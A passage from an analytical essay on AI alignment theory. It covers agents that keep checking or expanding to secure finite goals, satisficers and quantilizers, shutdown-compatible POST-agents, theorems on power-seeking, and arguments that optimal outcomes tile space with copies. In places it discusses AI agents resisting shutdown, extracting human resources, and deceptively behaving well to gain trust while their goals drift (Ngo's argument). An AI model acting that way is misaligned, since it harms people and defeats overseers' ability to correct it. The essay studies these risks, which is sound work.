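| Second | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| Third | 0.25% | 0.125% | 0.00125 | 0.00025 |
| Fourth | 0.125% | 0.0625% | 0.000625 | −0.000375 |

If checking doesn't reduce the agent's utility, the agent never stops. After 30 checks, its doubt that it has reached the target state is about one in a hundred billion, and a 31st check is still better than doing nothing. If each check reduces utility by 0.001, the agent stops after three, because a fourth would gain less than that.

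The agent also stops checking when the penalty per check is much smaller. The nth check gains 0.01/2^n, so the agent makes 13 checks if the penalty is one millionth per check and 23 if it is one billionth.

However, this assumes that every check uses the same amount of resources, which is unlikely. A second count with the same camera repeats the camera's errors, so the agent may need a better camera, then a different kind of sensor, then a laboratory to test the sensors. Suppose the first check uses one unit of resources and each later check uses twice as much as the one before. With a penalty of a billionth per unit, the agent makes 12 checks and uses 4,095 units. With a penalty a million times smaller, it makes 22 checks and uses about 4.2 million units. So an agent with a very small penalty will stop eventually, but it may use a lot of resources first.

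The agent's score also has to include penalties for harming the things people care about. Soares contrasts the broom's score with a sketch of Mickey's own, which includes −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 for a death and "a whole lot more". If we add these terms together, raising the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99% gains 0.0009, which is worthwhile only if it adds less than about a one in 11,000 chance of a flood and less than about a one in 1.1 billion chance of a death. A broom with Mickey's full list would put the bucket down, but one penalized only for floods would still ignore every other kind of damage.

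A penalty for lateness does not solve the problem. An agent that must fill the cauldron as soon as possible won't spend years building equipment first, because that would delay the job. Once the cauldron seems full, though, the agent has the same reason to check as it would without the penalty, since a late success is still better than none.

These arguments describe an ideal maximiser, which may never be built. In a forum comment, Jemal Young objects that there is so far no empirical basis for thinking that an AI would become a maximiser to reduce its uncertainty, and observes that models trained to be helpful do stop. This observation is some evidence about how current training works, but it doesn't refute the calculation, which applies only to agents that maximise expected utility with no penalty for effort.

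### Accepting "good enough"

One obvious remedy is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level, instead of a maximiser. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose level is 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, its expected utility is 9, so it doesn't build more or keep counting the ones it has.

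Armstrong argues that a satisficer may still turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the satisficer can expect at least as many paperclips if a maximiser takes over. Rewriting its own code may also be easier than carrying out a complicated plan to reach 9 paperclips as a satisficer. The rewrite keeps the goal of making paperclips and changes only how hard the agent pursues it.

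A commenter called BruceyB gave a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. A satisficer would accept the 9, so Sally expects only 8.5 before the toss, which is below her target. If she were a maximiser, she would hold out for 10 and expect exactly 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

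Armstrong's title claims more than his argument shows. A satisficer has no preference among the options that reach its level, so becoming a maximiser is just one acceptable option, and an agent that already expects 9 paperclips doesn't need it. Sally could also decide before the toss to refuse the 9 paperclips and stick to that plan without rewriting anything, as other commenters pointed out, although she would then be acting just as a maximiser would. Armstrong concludes that, without very well-designed safeguards, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. The argument seems to support a weaker but still worrying conclusion, that the satisficing rule sets a minimum for results but no maximum for effort, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid a drastic plan.

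"Satisficer" is also ambiguous. If the limit applies to the expected number of paperclips, the agent would accept a 10^−100 chance of making 10^101 of them, since the expected number is 10. It would reject that gamble if the limit applied to the paperclips themselves, so that any beyond nine added nothing, but it would then be an ordinary expected utility maximiser with a ceiling and would have the same reason as the broom to keep checking. The discussion under Armstrong's post also considers a rule that expected utility must never fall below the required level once it has reached it. An agent with that rule could blind itself or turn itself off when its expected utility reached 9, so that no new evidence could lower it.

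### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting how far an agent's choices can depart from ordinary ones. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with the example of a maximiser that has to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how often people take that action when doing the same task. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by their original probabilities.

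A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If people doing a task cause a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer with q at 1% will cause one at most once in 10,000 times.

Suppose that 90% of people asked to fill a cauldron fill it and glance at it, 9.9% fill it and check again, and 0.1% never stop fetching water. The endless plan ranks highest by the broom's score, so a maximiser always chooses it. A quantilizer with q at 10% chooses it one time in a hundred. With q at 0.1%, the endless plan is the only one the quantilizer can choose, so it behaves like the maximiser.

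A larger q is therefore safer, and a smaller q gets better results by the agent's own score. The method also needs a base distribution in which disasters are rare and good results reasonably common. If almost nobody can do the task, most of the top 1% of human attempts will fail too. The limit also applies only to a single choice. If a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, a quantilizer with q at 10% that chooses afresh each time can make that sequence up to a thousand times as likely. It could instead choose a whole plan at once, but it would then need a reliable base distribution over whole plans.

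### Letting people stop the agent

People might be able to stop an agent that won't stop by itself, but Soares explains that a broom has a reason to prevent this if it expects a lower score when suspended. One attempted fix adjusts the score so that the broom expects the same score whether or not someone presses the suspend button. The broom then has no reason to tamper with the button, but it also plans as if nobody will ever press it. It would approve an update that deleted the code for responding to the button.

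In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a different change to the agent's preferences. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent may prefer a ten-step life with more paperclips to a ten-step life with fewer, but it has no preference between any ten-step life and any eleven-step life, however many paperclips each contains. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses between them at random.

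A single utility function can't represent this pattern. If a ten-step life had the same utility as every eleven-step life, all eleven-step lives would have equal utility, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the ones with more paperclips. Thornley's agents therefore have incomplete preferences.

He illustrates the effect with an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip in the first step and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more in the second. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of surviving to make two. An ordinary maximiser resists, because the expected total is 1.8 paperclips for resisting and 1.2 for allowing shutdown. The POST-agent instead compares lives of equal length. Allowing shutdown gives one paperclip rather than none in a one-step life, and three rather than two in a two-step life, so the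 agent allows it.

Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, implies that the agent never resists shutdown when resisting requires a sacrifice. One condition is that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't sacrifice anything to change their odds. Another is that it never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. He argues, but doesn't prove, that competent future agents will meet these conditions by default. He also argues that resisting almost always requires some sacrifice, because it uses resources the agent could have put toward its goal, and that developers can train agents to satisfy POST. So far, he and his colleagues have tested the training method on simple reinforcement learning agents.

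Thornley discusses several weak points himself. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient place. It might also treat surviving an attempt at resistance as evidence of its own power, and the theorem may not determine what it does then. POST-agents can also be reckless. In one example, an agent that earns money for its user steals $2 instead of earning $1, even though the theft makes shutdown almost certain and will probably lose the user $100 that the agent would have made later. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

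POST does not make an agent with a finite target stop on its own. If two lives have the same length, the one with an extra check that has no downside still has a higher chance of success, so a POST-broom would keep fetching water until someone pressed the button. The theorem concerns resistance to shutdown and does not limit the damage an agent does before shutdown. People would have to notice the problem in time, and a reckless agent might quickly do things that retraining can't undo.

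### Which finite targets stay finite

If a reach-once goal doesn't penalize effort, it can lead to open-ended expansion, and it also gives the agent no reason to be careful. Once the box has held ten paperclips, nothing that happens later can undo that. The agent therefore needs to consider only the possibility that it has failed, in which case almost any further attempt helps. It could take the planet apart to build better instruments without lowering its score.

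An agent with a keep goal has more reason for caution, because a drastic check might destroy the paperclips. If it sees a one in a billion chance that their number is wrong, and a one in a million chance that the check would wreck the box, it leaves the box alone. But a keep goal without an end date can lead to expansion even if the agent knows exactly what is in the box, since there is always another threat to defend against. If the agent is penalized for effort and side effects, it will stop adding guards once the penalty for another one outweighs the extra protection, so it can keep guarding the box indefinitely without having to expand.

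A deadline limits expansion by limiting the time available. An agent with ten minutes to fill the box can't build much, while one with a century has time for the sort of growth in the two-agent model and, if there is no penalty on effort, a reason to turn everything it gains into guards and sensors. After the deadline it can no longer correct a mistake, so checking is worthless. An agent with no penalty on effort might still keep guarding the box in case its clock is fast, but a tiny penalty would be enough to stop it.

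A near deadline makes a finite target fairly safe, and so does a penalty on effort and side effects if it is large enough and covers the right things. Neither helps if part of the system has an open-ended goal. Soares gives the example of a subprocess that tries to optimise the system's use of memory. The size of the target matters much less. An agent that wants ten paperclips has the same reason to check its count again as one that wants a million, if both are equally unsure they have reached the target and face the same penalty for checking.

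## Does valuing only the final state lead an agent to acquire resources?

An agent that values only the final state usually has a reason to acquire resources, because having more resources lets it choose from more final states. But an agent that values every moment usually has the same reason, and so do many agents whose utility depends on the whole history. The reason weakens or disappears when the agent cares enough about its own actions, or about details so fine that every action leaves a trace in them.

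### Any behaviour fits some goal

Arguments that advanced AI will seek power often start from the idea of coherence. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay that rejects this approach, sets out the usual steps. Certain theorems are supposed to show that an agent which doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility will sometimes pick a strategy when a better one is available. The argument continues that advanced agents won't make that mistake, so they will act like maximisers. Writers then typically suggest that such agents will pursue goals, gather power and resources, and resist shutdown.

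In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the last step of the argument. Whatever an agent does, some utility function over histories ranks that exact course of events above every other, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also explains. AI Impacts' reply to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that just twitches. The creature maximises a utility function that scores 1 for that exact series of twitches and 0 for anything else. So if we know only that an agent is coherent, we can't predict anything it will do.

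AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point with an example borrowed from Yudkowsky, in which a restaurant customer repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back. The customer is wasting his money if he cares only about which pizza he ends up with, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. To predict that a competent customer won't keep swapping, an observer must assume that he cares about the result.

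Restricting a goal to future states therefore restores some predictions. It takes a further argument to show that acquiring resources is one of them.

### Keeping options open

Suppose an agent moves left or right, and then up or down. If it goes left, both second moves lead to the same final state, X. If it goes right, up leads to Y and down leads to Z. We don't know what the agent wants, so we give each final state a random utility, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the three states is equally likely to have the highest utility, so going right is the best first move two-thirds of the time.

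Now suppose the agent cares about its actions instead, and each sequence (left-up, left-down, right-up and right-down) has a random utility. Two of the four begin with right, so right is best only half the time. This depends on the agent still having a choice of two moves after going left, even though they change nothing else in the world. If going left ended the episode, there would be three sequences, and right would again be best two-thirds of the time.

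Alex Turner proved general results of this kind, first for Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds where the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In these worlds, most reward functions favour options that keep more long-run outcomes open. Turner's *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* extends the argument to any agent that maximises expected utility when choosing among finitely many lotteries over outcomes.

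Turner's argument works without a probability distribution over goals. Any three different scores, say 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, can be assigned to X, Y and Z in six ways. In four of the six, the highest score falls on Y or Z, so going right is better in two thirds of the variants. More generally, if one move leads to a single outcome and another leads to n different ones, the second move is at least as good as the first in at least n out of every n + 1 variants.

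His main example is an agent that looks at a black-and-white image and changes one pixel at a time. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does later affects what it sees. If it flips the second pixel, it stays in control. If the image has four pixels and the agent can flip one or none at each step, it has five possible actions. After the first move, it has four steps left.

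| What the goal scores | Possible outcomes after dying | Possible outcomes after surviving | Chance that surviving is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 16 | 94.1% |
| Everything the agent observes | 1 | 625 | 99.8% |
| Everything it observes and does | 625 | 625 | 50% |

The surviving agent can reach all 16 possible images through 5⁴ = 625 different series of images. The dead agent sees only one series of images, but it can still choose among 625 series of useless actions. If its goal may rank series of actions too, dying does not leave it worse off on average. Turner remarks that the best behaviour for a random goal of this kind looks like random twitching.

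Survival is therefore best for a larger share of random goals about the observation history than of random goals about the final state, and the gap widens in longer episodes. With 49 steps left, there are still only 16 final images, but about 2 × 10³⁴ observation histories. Dying is best for one in 17 random goals about the final state, but only about one in 2 × 10³⁴ random goals about the observation history.

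The tendency to keep options open therefore does not come from valuing only the final state. The tendency is stronger in an agent that cares about everything it sees along the way, provided that its own actions matter to it only through what it sees. If the camera also displayed the agent's last action, the effect would vanish again. Turner's state-based case does not require a terminal-state utility either. His agent maximises its average reward per step and stays in its last state forever, so a time-extended utility gives the same ranking as one that depends only on the final state.

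A similar effect appears in computer chess, outside these theorems. A commenter under Turner's post describes an old experiment, associated with Beal and Smith, in which a chess program gave positions random values. Versions that searched further ahead still beat those that searched less far. A branch with more possible continuations is more likely to contain an extreme value, so the deeper search tended to choose moves that left the program's pieces more mobile, which helps in chess.

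The theorems count goals but don't measure how likely an AI is to have each one. If training favours simple goals, for instance, the proportions could be quite different. In May 2023, Turner added a note to the post calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thinks it treats a reward function as if it were the agent's goal, when reward mostly updates the network during training, and he points out that real systems don't behave optimally. This criticism affects any attempt to predict a trained system from its reward function, but it matters less for the tiling scenario, which assumes an agent that pursues a goal extremely well.

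### From options to resources

Turner also notes that his theorems don't directly show that agents will seek money or social influence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's 2016 workshop paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, models resources explicitly. It divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The actions available in a region depend on the resources allocated there, and they may use up resources or produce new ones.

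Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the agent a terminal-state utility, meaning that the value of a history is the value of its final state. That value is the sum of a separate score for each region. They then ask what the agent does in a region it doesn't care about, such as the one where humans live.

Their central notion is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that may borrow resources but never uses them up, and that at some point produces something extra. They prove three theorems about it:

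1. If a cheap lunch in a region the agent doesn't care about is compatible with one of its best plans, then at least one best plan extracts resources there.
2. If those resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every best plan extracts resources there.
3. The same holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is larger than the most the region's state could matter to it.

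Suppose the agent can score 100 elsewhere without touching the Earth, and the state of the Earth can change its score by at most 5. If the Earth's resources would raise the score elsewhere to 106, the agent takes them. If they would raise it only to 104, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent takes them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for one unit of energy, permanently turning that cell into an X. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and some regions may count for more than others.

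For example, suppose the human region contains 1010 and another region contains 0000, with each 1 in the other region worth one point. If the agent gives the human region no weight, it burns all four human cells to turn the other region into 1111, which scores 4. Leaving the human region alone would score only 2, because the agent would have to burn two cells in the other region to change the remaining two. If a 1 in the human region is worth a quarter of a point, the agent still burns everything there. If it is worth two points, the agent turns the human region into 1111 instead. Humans who wanted to keep 1010 lose it in all three cases.

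The proofs hardly depend on the agent valuing only the final state. Extracting resources from a region the agent ignores leaves the other regions unchanged at every step, so an agent that added up their value over time would also lose nothing by extracting. An agent whose utility over histories penalised extraction itself might refuse. As in Turner's example, the conclusion depends on the agent not caring how it gets its result.

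Benson-Tilsen and Soares disagree with some critics' argument that a powerful AI would leave humans alone because there are so many resources elsewhere. They answer that the agent can take both those resources and the Earth's. They think the agent would gain more from taking the Earth's resources than it would use up in doing so, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. By the same reasoning, they argue that the agent trades with humans only while it gains more from trading than it would from taking what they have.

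This answer is persuasive for an agent that can seize the Earth using few resources, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume this ability in their model without showing that an agent could have it. The model also places the agent outside the universe it acts on and requires perfect maximisation, which they acknowledge no real system could achieve.

### What randomly chosen desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that we can predict much about an agent whose goals we don't know. He tests Bostrom's list of goals that are supposed to help almost any agent: survival, keeping its final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Before we learn what she wants, we have the same expectation of how well each possible world would satisfy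 her. We think she is as likely to like a world more than we expect as less, and we can't infer how she feels about one world from how she feels about another.

Gallow proves that, under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision. This is because swapping all her likes for equally strong dislikes, and her dislikes for equally strong likes, would reverse her preference, and the swapped desires are just as probable as the originals. So in a simple choice between seizing a power station and writing a poem, random desires make her no more likely to prefer one than the other.

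Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance, if the random desires follow a normal distribution. An act that is certain to lead to one world has the value of a single random draw, which may be very high or very low. An act that could lead to any of a hundred worlds with equal probability has the average value of a hundred draws, which will probably be close to the middle. When there are three or more options, the certain act is therefore more likely to have the highest value. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources leaves less to chance, and suspects that an agent's improving its own cognition would leave more.

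Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she can choose between *a* and *b* later, or change her desires now so that she will choose *a*. Keeping her desires lets her pick the better of two worlds, while changing them gives her only one. If all three worlds have the same distribution of values, keeping her desires is best two times in three, by the same arithmetic as the choice between left and right.

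The last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one per day, and the game ends when she takes one. On the first day, she is much more likely to wait than to take the prize. If the distributions are equal and she must take the last prize if she reaches it, the probability that she waits on the first day is four in five.

This is consistent with Turner's result, even though Gallow lets Sia care about her own choices, because taking a prize ends the game. If Sia could keep pressing useless buttons afterwards, and might care which ones she pressed, the two first moves could lead to the same number of sequences and the bias would disappear.

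More choices also don't necessarily mean a longer life. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying and face the same choice again if she survives. Because playing allows more later choices, random desires make her more likely to play, all else being equal.

Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. His argument works well against someone who infers danger from complete ignorance of an AI's goals, but it does not show that a paperclip maker would leave available steel unused. If we know that an agent values every extra paperclip equally, and places no value on what it does to make them, we no longer need to draw its desires at random.

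In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about power, which he defines as the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. He also uses random utilities, but assumes only that they favour no outcome in advance, rule nothing out and almost never rank all outcomes equally.

Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers every lottery another position does, plus some more. If the first position also lets the agent adjust each of the second's lotteries by moving a little probability from any outcome to any other, the agent chooses the first with probability 1. Money, energy and computing power might expand an agent's options in this way, though Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. Survival usually expands them too, since a living agent can often do nothing and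 get the same result as if it were dead.

These conditions are hard to meet, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. They also require that both positions can lead to the same outcomes. If the description of an outcome included every choice the agent had made, as in the decisions Gallow considers most realistic, no position could lead to every outcome that another can.

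Tarsney gives looser definitions of power that compare ranges of different outcomes, and proves weaker results for them. But he also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and gives the others 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3, so neither position is more powerful for both agents.

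The ranking problem matters much less for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For almost every goal, seeking such a position is better than settling for an ordinary one, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or the attempt would greatly worsen them. Tarsney thinks the theorems are relatively uninformative about a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can dominate. His results best support the tiling scenario in the kind of world it assumes, where an agent can get nearly absolute power.

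Tarsney leaves open what happens when agents have preferences about their own actions. He suggests that if we know nothing about those preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still tend to seek power on balance. That seems right if agents have these preferences in addition to preferences about outcomes. But Turner's example shows that the tendency can disappear completely if preferences about actions replace preferences about outcomes.

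### Would a strong AI care only about the future?

None of these coherence theorems shows what kind of goal a strong AI would have. One reply to Shah is that if training rewards later outcomes, strategies that run in circles score badly, so training will remove a preference for running in circles. But this argument relies on facts about how people build AI, which the theorems don't supply. Shah himself thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents.

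In 2021 Byrnes argued that strong AIs could have other preferences besides preferences about the future. He sketched a paperclip maker that scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and chooses a plan that does well on both. The second idea is not a ranking of final states, because an agent that cared only about humans being in control at the end could disempower them now and restore their power later.

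Such an agent could still make long-term plans, and it would have a reason not to remove its own concern for human control, because a plan to remove it would score badly. Byrnes accepts that the agent would produce fewer paperclips than one that cared only about paperclips. He leaves open how it would learn the two ideas and what it would do when they no longer clearly apply.

Critics think most of the difficulty lies in those open questions. An agent that is good at making plans work might find plans that only appear to leave humans in control. And unless designers specify exactly how the agent trades one score against the other, they can assume a different trade-off for each case and convince themselves that the design is safe. These objections show that mixed preferences would not be enough to make a strong AI safe, though they don't show that such an AI must care only about the future.

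Byrnes sees very good reasons to expect powerful AIs to have preferences about the distant future, but he disputes that these must be their only preferences. In 2021 he had the impression that Yudkowsky expected them to have no others, partly because Yudkowsky had compared a paperclip maximiser to a malfunctioning time machine that produces whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips later.

When Byrnes attributed the view to Yudkowsky again in a 2025 post, commenters objected. One pointed out that Yudkowsky usually states an agent's preferences as an assumption, and that he explicitly allows people to value the feeling of certainty when making a decision. Another said that Yudkowsky thinks of utility as covering whole courses of events. Byrnes added a caveat to the post and stopped making the claim, though he still suspected that Yudkowsky had not applied the point to the rest of his thinking.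 The time-machine comparison describes an agent that cares only about later results, but it doesn't establish that Yudkowsky thought every strong AI would be like that.

Whether an agent seeks resources also depends on how far ahead it looks. Byrnes observes that an agent with preferences about the world in ten years would probably seek power, whatever those preferences were. An agent that cared only about the next five seconds, and then got new preferences, would look much less like a goal-seeker, because it would have almost no time to use anything it acquired.

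Another objection is that states can contain records of the past, which blurs the line between states and histories. If a logbook listed every event as it happened, an agent could care only about what the logbook contains in 2050 and still, in effect, care about everything that happened before then. Byrnes replies that it depends on whether the agent can tamper with the logbook. If it can, it will write in the events it prefers, which is the sort of scheming people expect from an agent that cares only about results. If it can't, then the agent has preferences about history, and the logbook is just the way its designers gave it those preferences.

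The same problem arises in a more extreme form if the laws of nature are reversible in time. The exact position and motion of every particle in 2050 would then determine everything that happened earlier, so any ranking of histories up to 2050 would also be a ranking of exact final states. Byrnes calls this an irrelevant technicality. A preference for telling the truth now would become a preference about atoms in 2050 that is too complicated for anyone to realistically write down as a goal.

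Turner notes that when the dynamics are reversible and the agent observes everything, each series of actions leads to a different state, and the tendency to keep options open disappears. So even a goal that depends only on the final state may give an agent no general reason to acquire resources, if the goal can assign unrelated values to states that differ by a single atom. A count of paperclips, by contrast, gives the same score to every arrangement of atoms that contains the same number of paperclips, whatever the agent destroyed to make them.

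## Why would the best outcome be one configuration repeated everywhere?

An agent that adds up separate scores for separate objects usually does best by making copies of whichever object scores highest for the resources it uses. Valuing only the final state doesn't by itself lead to repetition, since the agent could want that state to be a varied civilisation in which no two towns are alike.

### Adding up separate scores

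A goal is additive if its total value is the sum of separate scores for separate objects or regions. If x_r is whatever region r contains, and v is the rule that scores it, the value of a state s is

u(s) = Σ_r v(x_r)

What the agent puts in one region doesn't affect the score of any other, so it can plan each region separately. If every region has the same materials and the same scoring rule, the same choice is best in all of them. Suppose there are 100 regions, and each has room for a heap of paperclips worth 5 points, a heap of stamps worth 4 or a library worth 3. The agent gets the highest total, 500, by putting paperclips everywhere. Each library it built instead would lower the total by 2 points, even the first, so it builds none.

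If the goal depends on the universe as a whole, a library's value depends on what else exists. The first library might be worth more than all the paperclips, but a second one with the same books might add almost nothing.

Both kinds of goal can apply to the final state or to every moment.

| | Additive | Dependent on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Scored at the end | The number of paperclips at time T | How varied and flourishing civilisation is at time T |
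| Scored over time | The number of paperclips, added up over every second until T | How varied and flourishing civilisation is, added up over every year until T |

Only the two additive goals lead to tiling. An agent that cares only about civilisation at time T might treat people very badly before then, but it has no reason to fill the universe with identical objects.

A goal scored over time can lead to repetition across time instead of space. If each moment is scored separately, the agent does best by finding the highest-scoring state and keeping the world as close to it as possible. Such an agent might hold a varied civilisation at its best moment and never let it develop. To value development, it would need a history utility, which scores whole sequences of states.

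Additive goals don't always lead to copies of one thing either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent adds up scores for separate regions, but each region may have its own scoring rule, so the best contents can differ from place to place. The scored units can also be large. An agent that adds up scores for whole planets might copy the best planet everywhere, including its cities, forests and philosophical debates. Even when additivity leads to copies, it doesn't explain why they would be small or worthless.

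### Dividing 100 units of matter

Suppose an agent has 100 units of matter and can make two kinds of object, each requiring one unit. It makes *a* objects of the first kind and *b* of the second. Its utility function could be *u* = 2*a* + *b*, or it could be *u* = 2 ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more slowly as the amount grows.

| Objects of the first kind (a) | Objects of the second kind (b) | 2a + b | 2 ln a + ln b |
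|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 200 | minus infinity |
| 90 | 10 | 190 | 11.30 |
| 67 | 33 | 167 | 11.91 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 11.74 |
| 10 | 90 | 110 | 9.10 |

With the first function, the agent makes 100 objects of the first kind, because replacing one with an object of the second kind always loses 2 points and gains 1. With the second function, an extra object of the first kind adds about 2/a points, and an extra object of the second kind adds about 1/b. The best division makes these equal, so a is twice b, which gives about 67 and 33. At 90 and 10, replacing an object of the first kind with one of the second loses about 0.02 points and gains about 0.1.

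The logarithmic function is also a sum, but it adds two scores, one for each kind of object. The value of a single object depends on how many others of its kind exist, so the goal isn't additive over objects.

Only the first agent tiles, but both use all the matter. If the supply doubles to 200 units, the first agent gains 200 points and the second gains 3 ln 2, or about 2.1. The second agent gains the same 2.1 from every later doubling, so it never has enough. A taste for variety changes what the agent makes and does not limit how much matter it wants. (Whether people could survive alongside an agent with mixed goals is a separate question.)

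An agent can also have an additive goal alongside others. Suppose its utility is 2a + 20 ln b, where a and b are the numbers of two kinds of object, each made from one unit of matter. The agent makes objects of the second kind until another would add no more than the 2 points it could get from one of the first kind, which happens at b = 10 however much matter there is. With 100 units, objects of the first kind take up 90% of the matter, and with a million units they take up 99.999%. As this agent gains resources, it looks more like a tiler, though it still cares about the second kind.

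### Why the copies would be small

The additive agent maximises the number of points it gets from each unit of matter. The two kinds of object in this example require the same amount of matter. If the second kind needed only a third as much, a unit of matter would yield 3 points when made into the second kind and 2 when made into the first, so the agent would fill space with the second kind instead.

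The usual picture has molecular squiggles rather than large ones because smaller things take fewer resources to make. If each thing scores one point, the best thing to make is the smallest that still counts. In *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky observes that we mostly don't build paperclips the size of skyscrapers or buy hundred-thousand-dollar cookies instead of one-dollar ones, because the waste would leave us with less of what we enjoy. He expects a very wide variety of utility functions to have their best outcomes around large numbers of small things.

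An ordinary paperclip weighs about a gram. If the agent's rule also accepts a paperclip-shaped structure that weighs a billionth of a gram, the agent can get a billion points from the steel in one ordinary paperclip. As with the molecular smiley faces, the outcome depends on which objects the rule accepts.

The argument relies on each object scoring one point regardless of its size. If an object's score were proportional to its mass, the agent wouldn't care how large the objects were. If the score were the square of the mass, 100 objects of one unit each would score 100, while one object of 100 units would score 10,000. The agent would then build one huge paperclip, so the best outcome would contain no repetition even though the goal is still a sum over objects. An agent that values every moment might also prefer larger paperclips if they last longer.

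Yudkowsky thinks the squiggles are more likely to be small than chance would suggest, but his argument doesn't depend on their size. He writes that they could be giant mechanical clocks or pieces of nickel as large as a solar system. His argument does require that they have no value "even from a very cosmopolitan and embracing perspective". That claim needs separate support, because an additive goal could also fill space with copies of something wonderful.

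### Ngo's argument from simplicity

In 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument that very intelligent AIs would tend to acquire additive goals with worthless objects. He offered it as a version of Yudkowsky's ideas that made sense to him, without claiming to endorse it or that Yudkowsky would. It has three premises:

1. As AIs become more intelligent, their representations of the world become more compressed.
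2. The simplest goals are decomposable and broad in scope, which makes them resemble squiggle-maximising.
3. The pressure in the first premise continues as AIs become extremely intelligent, so their goals converge on something like squiggle-maximising.

The first premise comes from the view that intelligence is the ability to find and use patterns. Someone who recognises a cat in a grid of pixels can remember "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel, much as a compression program stores a rule in place of a long string of data. Marcus Hutter is the best-known advocate of this view and created a prize for compressing text. Ngo doesn't say which part of training does the compressing. He compares training to science, where a breakthrough may come from debate, solitary reasoning or a dream, but always involves a more compact account of the evidence.

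Ngo calls a goal "decomposable" if one can evaluate it by scoring many parts separately and adding up the results, so his decomposable goals include the additive ones. They are simpler because they need no rules about how the parts interact. A goal about squiggles only has to describe a squiggle, while a goal about a friendship or a city has to describe how its many parts fit together.

A decomposable goal might still apply only to a small area. An agent that wanted as many squiggles as possible in one room would soon have little use for more resources. But "room" is a human concept with awkward edge cases, such as a cupboard or a room with a missing wall. Ngo suggests that it would be simpler to define the boundary in scientific terms, such as "in our lightcone", the region of space and time that a signal from here could ever reach. He first wrote about unbounded goals, but changed this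 after the mathematician Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions conflict with some standard conditions of rationality. Ngo says that arguments about which goals are simplest are very vague and speculative, and claims only that this one is plausible.

Developers would give a low reward to an AI that started making squiggles, but Ngo argues that this might not prevent the last step. An AI that understands its situation might behave as its developers want so that they trust it and give it more power later, which AI safety researchers call deceptive alignment. Such an AI would act in much the same way whatever its long-term goal was, so rewarding good behaviour would no longer keep the goal from changing. If training also favours simpler internal representations, it could then push originally good goals towards squiggles without anyone noticing, because the AI's behaviour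 would stay the same.

In this step, deception explains why training wouldn't correct the goal, but only if the AI already has a long-term goal worth deceiving people for. If an AI behaved well because it valued behaving well, its goal would still affect its behaviour, so a change in that goal could lower its reward.

### Hedonium

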